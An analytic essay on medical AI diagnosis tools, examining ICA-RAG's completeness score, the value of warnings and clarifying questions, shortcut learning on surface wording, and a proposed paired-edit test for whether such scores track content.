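Telling the models to ask or decline when necessary made early diagnoses much less common, but the models then never diagnosed many of the cases. Early diagnoses were also less accurate than those made at the right section. This supports waiting, but the early and on-time diagnoses may have involved different kinds of patients, so the comparison doesn't show how much waiting for more evidence would have improved the same diagnosis.

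Safe-Psych tests whether a model asks for more information, not whether it asks a good question. A model could ask for a brain scan and receive the patient's psychiatric history. Together with MedClarify's results, this suggests that asking involves at least two skills, and that a system can have one without the other. The models Safe-Psych tested are also no longer the newest. The study of emergency scoring systems described earlier found that Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the right items almost as efficiently as an exact calculation did, although the list of relevant items was fixed in advance.

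### What makes a warning useful

A warning leaves the decision to the person who reads it, so its value depends on what that person does. It also depends heavily on the share of warnings that are justified. Suppose that 9% of descriptions are insufficient, as in Safe-Psych, and that the system flags 80% of these and 20% of the sufficient ones. Out of 1,000 descriptions, it would correctly flag 72 and wrongly flag 182, so only 28% of the warnings would be justified. A busy doctor might soon stop reading them. The other 18 insufficient descriptions would get no warning, and the doctor might take that as a sign that they were sufficient.

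The share of justified warnings would be higher for messages from patients, which more often lack important facts. The researchers selected the Safe-Psych notes for sufficient clinical detail, so 9% is probably low even for a hospital.

Measuring the rate of missed warnings requires many insufficient descriptions, but collections like this one contain few. The two psychiatrists agreed that a note was insufficient in only about 94 cases. Even if a warning system caught all 94, its true miss rate could be about 3%.

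A warning is also more useful if it identifies the missing fact and the reason to get it. ICA-RAG's general statement that information is sparse gives a doctor nothing specific to do. A specific warning might read "No blood pressure recorded for the left arm; a difference between the arms would suggest aortic dissection." This also works as a request for information, which is usually what is needed when a description is sparse.

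ICA-RAG also gives the diagnosis together with the warning. That can be reasonable for a doctor, who can treat the diagnosis as a suggestion, but a patient might remember the name of the disease and forget the caution. If the likely harm is serious, it is safer to withhold the name until someone supplies the missing fact, and meanwhile to give advice that doesn't depend on that fact.

### When waiting is the greater risk

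Pausing can also harm the patient by delaying treatment. As noted earlier, mortality from a dissection near the heart rises by roughly 1–2% per hour without surgery. If a death counts as 100 units of harm, each hour of waiting adds about 1 to 2 units of expected harm for such a patient. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right, a wrong diagnosis also counts as 100 units, and the missing fact would correct half of the errors. Pausing then prevents at most 5 units of expected harm, so it stops being worthwhile after between about two and a half and five hours.

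A half-hour CT scan is well within that limit. A surgeon has good reason to wait for it, because operating without it could mean opening the chest of a man who has no dissection or has one that needs only drugs. Sending the man home until an appointment next week would far exceed the limit.

For the decision to go to hospital, q is close to zero in the formula because the man's chest pain already justifies that advice, so the harm from even a small delay outweighs the value of the answer. The system should give the advice immediately and ask its questions while help is on the way.

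So in an urgent case, a system may need to proceed with one decision and pause on another. ICA-RAG can't do this, because it applies one score to one output, the diagnosis. MedClarify also works towards a diagnosis, and Wong and colleagues didn't assess whether its questions were clinically appropriate or safe. In their example, both versions of the system asked ten questions of a man who had had severe chest pain for an hour, and neither advised him during the interview to call an ambulance.

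## What goes wrong when a completeness score follows surface cues?

ICA-RAG's completeness score depends on a classifier whose only input is the wording of one sentence at a time. Some features of wording correlate with a sentence's importance without making it important. If the classifier relies on these surface cues, a polished description that lacks the decisive fact can score higher than a clumsy one that contains it, and changing the threshold won't correct that ranking.

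### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier to match the training labels as often as possible, using any feature that helps. Suppose the training set has 500 important sentences, 450 of which describe something abnormal, and 500 unimportant sentences, 450 of which describe something normal. A classifier that has learned only "abnormal means important" would be 90% accurate, and would score about the same on more records from the same source, even though it gets every important normal finding and every unimportant abnormal finding wrong. ICA-RAG's classifier agrees with its labelling procedure 86% of the time, which doesn't show whether it learned medicine, a rule like this one, or some mixture.

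Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it as relying on an accessible cue that doesn't represent the intended clinical relation, and failing when the cue is removed or reversed or the model is used in a new setting. A correlation in the training data isn't enough to show shortcut learning, because the model may not use it. Jia and colleagues didn't test which cues their classifier uses, so the cues below are only possible shortcuts.

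Sentence length is one surface cue that a completeness score can follow, since the sentences that trainees marked as important in MedPAIR were longer on average. Masking probably strengthens the link between length and importance, because removing a long sentence deletes more facts and is more likely to change the diagnosis.

Abnormal-sounding words are the surface cue the classifier most likely follows. It rarely mistakes an unimportant sentence for a critical one but often mistakes a useful sentence for a critical one, as we would expect if it mostly separates abnormal findings from normal ones. Jia and colleagues describe C sentences as typically "non-pathological".

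Numbers often accompany test results, and the models in MedPAIR overrated extreme values. The invented man's arm pressures matter because they differ by 46 mmHg, but a classifier could assign label A to the sentence that reports them just because it contains four numbers. It would then assign the same label if the pressures in both arms were equal.

Each part of a medical record also has its stock phrases. "CT shows" often introduces a decisive finding, while past history such as "he had his appendix removed at 20" rarely matters. The appendix removal doesn't matter for the invented man, but it would make appendicitis very unlikely in a man with pain low on the right side of his abdomen.

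Banning a type of word wouldn't solve the problem. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), researchers removed the skin information from several cases and had models score the same candidate diagnoses again. The preference for the target diagnosis grew in a hernia case and an influenza case, where that information had been a distraction, but shrank in a lupus case, because lupus often affects the skin.

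### Does splitting the record into sentences help?

Jia and colleagues split records into sentences because small models "often rely on superficial features" in long texts. Splitting prevents the classifier from using the record's total length or number of sections as shortcuts. But every cue described above can appear within a single sentence, and splitting removes the surrounding context that could correct for it.

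As evidence that the classifier works sensibly, the paper cites how easily models separate "normal diet and sleep" from "obvious purpura on both lower limbs". It attributes this to the difference in importance, but a classifier that had learned only to tell normal findings from abnormal ones would separate them just as easily. A better test would include important normal findings and unimportant abnormal ones. In a patient with suspected depression, for example, normal appetite and sleep are evidence against the disease, so "normal diet and sleep" deserves more than a C.

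Vocabulary also affects the training labels, because the search that separates B from C matches words. It may find the right document for "retrosternal pain" but not for "it hurts behind my breastbone". Jia and colleagues acknowledge that abbreviations, synonyms and doctors' different writing habits make their search less accurate. If the labels favour textbook terms, a classifier that reproduces them perfectly will have the same bias, and its biased predictions will be scored as correct.

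### Normal findings that matter

Sentence 8 of the invented man's description is "The ECG shows no ST elevation." It contains a "no" and reports a normal result, so a classifier that follows either cue would probably label it C. The assumed label in the worked example was B. Changing it to C lowers the man's score from 0.40 to 0.36, and ICA-RAG then leaves the sentence out of its searches.

Suppose the ECG had shown ST elevation. A sentence reporting this would sound alarming and might get an A, which would raise the score to 0.45. But ST elevation points towards a heart attack and would make this man's true diagnosis harder to reach. The score would then be higher with a misleading ECG than with a helpful one.

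The diagram described earlier shows how such a finding can become a C in the training data. The patient has a crooked mouth and slurred speech, apparently from facial neuritis, an inflammation of the nerve that moves the face. A stroke can cause the same symptoms, and the patient's normal limb tone and reflexes make a stroke somewhat less likely. But the search matches the sentence reporting these normal findings to a muscle disease instead of the right disease, so the sentence gets a C, and the classifier learns from that example.

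The low score in the paper's warning example may also have come from normal findings rather than a missing fact. Besides eight years of knee pain, the record lists normal blood and clotting tests, normal scans of the leg arteries and veins, and no redness or swelling. If the classifier labelled these findings C, the record would have scored higher had the doctor skipped the tests.

Recognising the word "no" wouldn't be enough to handle negative findings. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) notes that medical reports also use "resolved", "removed" and "rule out". "Rule out" can mean that someone suspects a disease, as in "CT to rule out dissection".

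Popular tests can hide such faults. *Counting Clues* (2025) scored diagnoses on exam questions in three ways: ignoring negative findings, treating them as if they were present, and counting them as evidence of absence. The results were nearly the same, largely because the questions contained few negative findings. A model could do well on such questions without handling sentence 8 correctly.

### A polished description without the decisive fact

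The invented man's case could also be written like this: "58-year-old male with acute-onset retrosternal chest pain of two hours' duration. Background of long-standing essential hypertension. BP 178/96 mmHg on arrival, 12-lead ECG without ST-segment elevation." This version leaves out the tearing quality of the pain and the blood pressure in the left arm. But each sentence still uses the vocabulary of an important one and could be rated B, and three Bs would be enough for ICA-RAG to diagnose directly.

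A clinician might still notice the gap. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that automated aids can cause: following incorrect advice, and missing a problem that the aid didn't flag. A high completeness score could lead to both. The doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis of heart attack and not think of comparing the arms.

The closest evidence comes from studies of AI answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

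When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, so the questions in the two groups may have differed. Trusting the sources was also reasonable on average, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions with a supportive source and 66% of those without one. A completeness score could likewise help in most cases but make the remaining errors harder to catch.

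Other studies found smaller effects or different causes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, although the explanations contained errors.

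Tidy text may also reassure people even when it contains no advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students read cases in their original form, as conversations between two AI agents, and as AI-written summaries of the simulated patient's replies. The students recommended fewer tests and referrals, and more self-care, for the conversations and summaries than for the originals.

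The style may have reassured them, but the rewriting may also have lost or changed facts. The summarising model's instructions included an example meant to show how to avoid changing the content. In it, a patient with chest pain reports "no mention of a family history" of heart disease. The sample answer changed this to "no family history", which turned an unknown into a pertinent negative.

None of these studies showed clinicians a completeness score, so we can only infer from how they respond to other signs of reliability that they would check a high-scoring description less carefully. One possible safeguard is to have doctors list the facts needed for the decision before they see the score. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

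### A plain account that contains it

The opposite error would affect a message such as "my chest feels like its ripping an it goes thru to my back. they did my blood presure in both arms an one was way lower". It lacks the exact readings but contains both decisive facts. ICA-RAG's classifier was trained on medical records, which look little like these sentences. If it labelled both sentences C, the message would get the lowest possible score, and the system would have nothing to search with.

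Older diagnosing models also had trouble with such messages. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical content unchanged, and tested GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and a medical model. After the edits, advice about managing the problem at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than when a model answered the same message again. The effect was about 6 points for extra spaces, 7 for typos and 13 for exaggerated language.

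The changes also made the models wrongly advise self-care about 4 percentage points more often than they did in repeated runs. When the text contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

Diagnostic accuracy on cases written by clinicians fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of edit, including a switch to capital letters. It is odd that such different edits had nearly the same effect, and the testing procedure may have contributed.

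Newer models seem much less sensitive to a patient's writing style, at least when the case is easy. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) rewrote 400 real cases in six styles, including anxious, dialectal and low-education versions, without changing the medical facts. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.1%, and none of the five strongest models varied by as much as 3 points. Better models and easier cases probably account for part of the difference from the results in *The Medium is the Message*. Xia used common diseases with typical symptoms and complete records, so accuracy was near its ceiling. Xia suggests that style matters when a model interviews a patient but not when it receives a complete record at once. That can't be the whole explanation, because the patient messages in *The Medium is the Message* were also single submissions.

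The result also provides little evidence about small models. The two smallest in Xia's study, with 4 billion parameters each, gave the same leading diagnosis three times in a row for only 18% and 27% of cases, which was too inconsistent to show any effect of style. ICA-RAG's classifier is far smaller than either. It does a different job and gives consistent labels, but it may not handle plain speech as well as the large models do.

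Xia also shows how a measure based on matching words can go wrong. The study counted how many words from a reference list of facts reappeared in the models' answers. The share fell from 37.1% for standard medical prose to 30.3% for the low-education version, and from 40.4% to 10.7% for the main symptom alone. The models had written "a heavy pressure in the chest" where the list had "retrosternal crushing pain". Their diagnoses were as accurate as with the standard version, so the lower scores did not reflect a loss of information. A completeness score based on vocabulary would make the same mistake with the patient's own words, and might then block a description that the diagnosing model could handle.

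A completeness score that follows surface cues could affect many people. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a national assessment in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy, and a 2026 poll in which 32% had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. People who write plainly would get more warnings and questions, and the resulting delays would matter most in an emergency. Researchers have observed that writing style changes medical advice, but they didn't test a completeness score, so the extra warnings are an inference.

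Rewriting every message in clinical prose first isn't a safe solution either. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite patients' messages as neutral medical descriptions. The diagnosing models then produced shorter lists of diseases. A larger share of the listed diseases were plausible, but the lists covered fewer of the most likely and most dangerous ones. Models also wrote the reference lists of likely and dangerous diseases, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, a rewrite could raise the completeness score while making the model less likely to mention a dangerous disease such as aortic dissection.

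### Writing for the score

If a hospital monitored or rewarded completeness scores, its staff could raise them without learning anything new about a patient, by repeating the critical sentence, replacing plain words with technical ones, or leaving out normal findings. Leaving out normal findings is probably the most dangerous because it also saves time, so a doctor could start doing it without meaning to cheat.

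Repetition is already common in clinical notes. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than half of a note's content may be duplicated. Doctors didn't copy that text to raise a completeness score, but it would raise any score that counts repeated facts.

Patients may adapt their writing as well. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 18 of 25 participants reported that language models had helped them describe their symptoms clearly and professionally. Some of this help produced new facts, as when one model prompted a patient to check the colour and texture of secretions every day. A completeness check should encourage this kind of help, but a score based on surface cues could rise just as much when a model only improves the patient's vocabulary.

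An automatic writing tool that revised a description until it passed would be even riskier, because inventing a negative finding is easier than obtaining one. This harm is also an inference from the formula and known writing habits. A warning that names the missing fact would be harder to game than a score alone, because the doctor would have to obtain the fact or lie, while editing the prose can be enough to raise a score.

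### A test with paired edits

Researchers could test whether a score follows content or wording by changing one thing in a description and scoring both versions. The table lists several edits, the result a valid score should give for each, and ICA-RAG's score for the invented man under the labels assumed earlier. His score before any edit is 0.40, and sentences 2 and 6 of his description hold the decisive facts.

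| Edit | Valid score | ICA-RAG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace sentences 2 and 6 with neutral text of equal length | Falls sharply | 0.22 |
| Replace them with technical text that adds nothing | Falls sharply | 0.30 if labelled B, 0.40 if labelled A |
| Rewrite them in lay language | Stays the same | 0.40 if still labelled A, 0.22 if labelled C |
| Add ten neutral sentences | Stays the same | 0.25 |
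| Repeat sentence 2 | Stays the same | 0.45 |

The technical replacement could be "Blood pressure was recorded with an automated oscillometric cuff", which sounds medical but gives no reading. This would show whether the score responds to jargon. The lay version should get the same score as the original, but if the classifier labels the lay sentences C, it will score as if the facts had been deleted.

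Changing an abnormal value to a normal one needs more care, because a normal value can make a diagnosis less certain. If the invented man's left arm read 176/94, the comparison would still be informative, but a dissection would be less likely, and a valid completeness score might fall. The HEART score is a clearer example. If a patient has 3 points from the other four items, a normal troponin means low risk and a raised one means moderate risk, so either result determines the risk category. A valid completeness score should be equally high for both results and lower when the troponin is missing. A score that follows abnormal words would be about as low for a normal result as for a missing one.

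Negation needs a separate test pair. *NAST* (2026) uses "no pneumonia" and "aerated lungs" as two ways to report the same normal finding to models that interpret medical images. The equivalent for sentence 8 would be to replace "no ST elevation" with "the ST segments are level", which shouldn't change the score.

Existing studies show how to make such edits properly. *DeVisE* (2025) changed one vital sign or demographic detail at a time to produce 166,731 edited hospital notes, and used software to check that nothing else had changed. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows several changes when a fact appears more than once, which matters here because deleting one of two copies removes no information.

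A control edit is also useful because it separates the effect of losing information from the effect of editing. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) compares erasing the lesion with editing a distant part of the same image. In a text, the control could replace an unimportant sentence with another of the same length. Clinicians should also check the lay versions, since "one was way lower" omits the size of the difference and might not be enough for every decision.

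The results need a rule for passing. For each case, let f be the fall in the score after the decisive facts are gone, and let h be the largest change caused by any harmless edit. The score passes that case if

f > h.

For the invented man, f is 0.18 with the neutral replacement. Padding alone changes his score by 0.15, so ICA-RAG would pass only narrowly if the classifier handled lay language correctly. If the classifier labelled the lay sentences C, h would also be 0.18 and the score would fail. Researchers should report the share of cases that pass, because an average could hide a group of patients whose scores depend more on wording than on content.

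### How much text can a description lose?

*DistillNote* shows why length alone is a poor guide. Oss Boll and colleagues had language models summarise 64,734 hospital admission notes, then trained models to detect heart failure from the full notes or from the summaries. The shortest summaries averaged 87 words, compared with 412 for the full notes, a cut of 79%. (The paper also describes them as about 20 times smaller, but its own word counts give a factor of less than five.)

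The average AUROC, here the chance that a random patient with heart failure gets a higher risk estimate than one without it, fell from 0.939 to 0.900. This is a small drop for such a large cut, though the share of such pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 6% to 10%. The drop also varied by model. AUROC fell by only 0.018 for DeepSeek-R1 but by 0.068 for Phi-4, a smaller model.

The models that wrote the summaries had instructions to keep the facts that a completeness check should look for, such as significant abnormalities and pertinent negatives from the physical examination. Heart failure also leaves many traces in a record, including the patient's medical history and medicines, and one trace can make up for the loss of another. But a diagnosis of aortic dissection can depend on a single comparison between two arms. Deleting the few words that record it could harm the invented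 man more than deleting 325 words harmed most of the patients in *DistillNote*.

A summary can also be accurate but leave out something important. A language model judge rated the shortest summaries best for avoiding invented facts, but predictions of heart failure made from them were the worst. Such summaries would be a useful addition to the paired edits. A valid score should stay nearly the same for most of them and fall when the shorter text no longer supports the patient's diagnosis.
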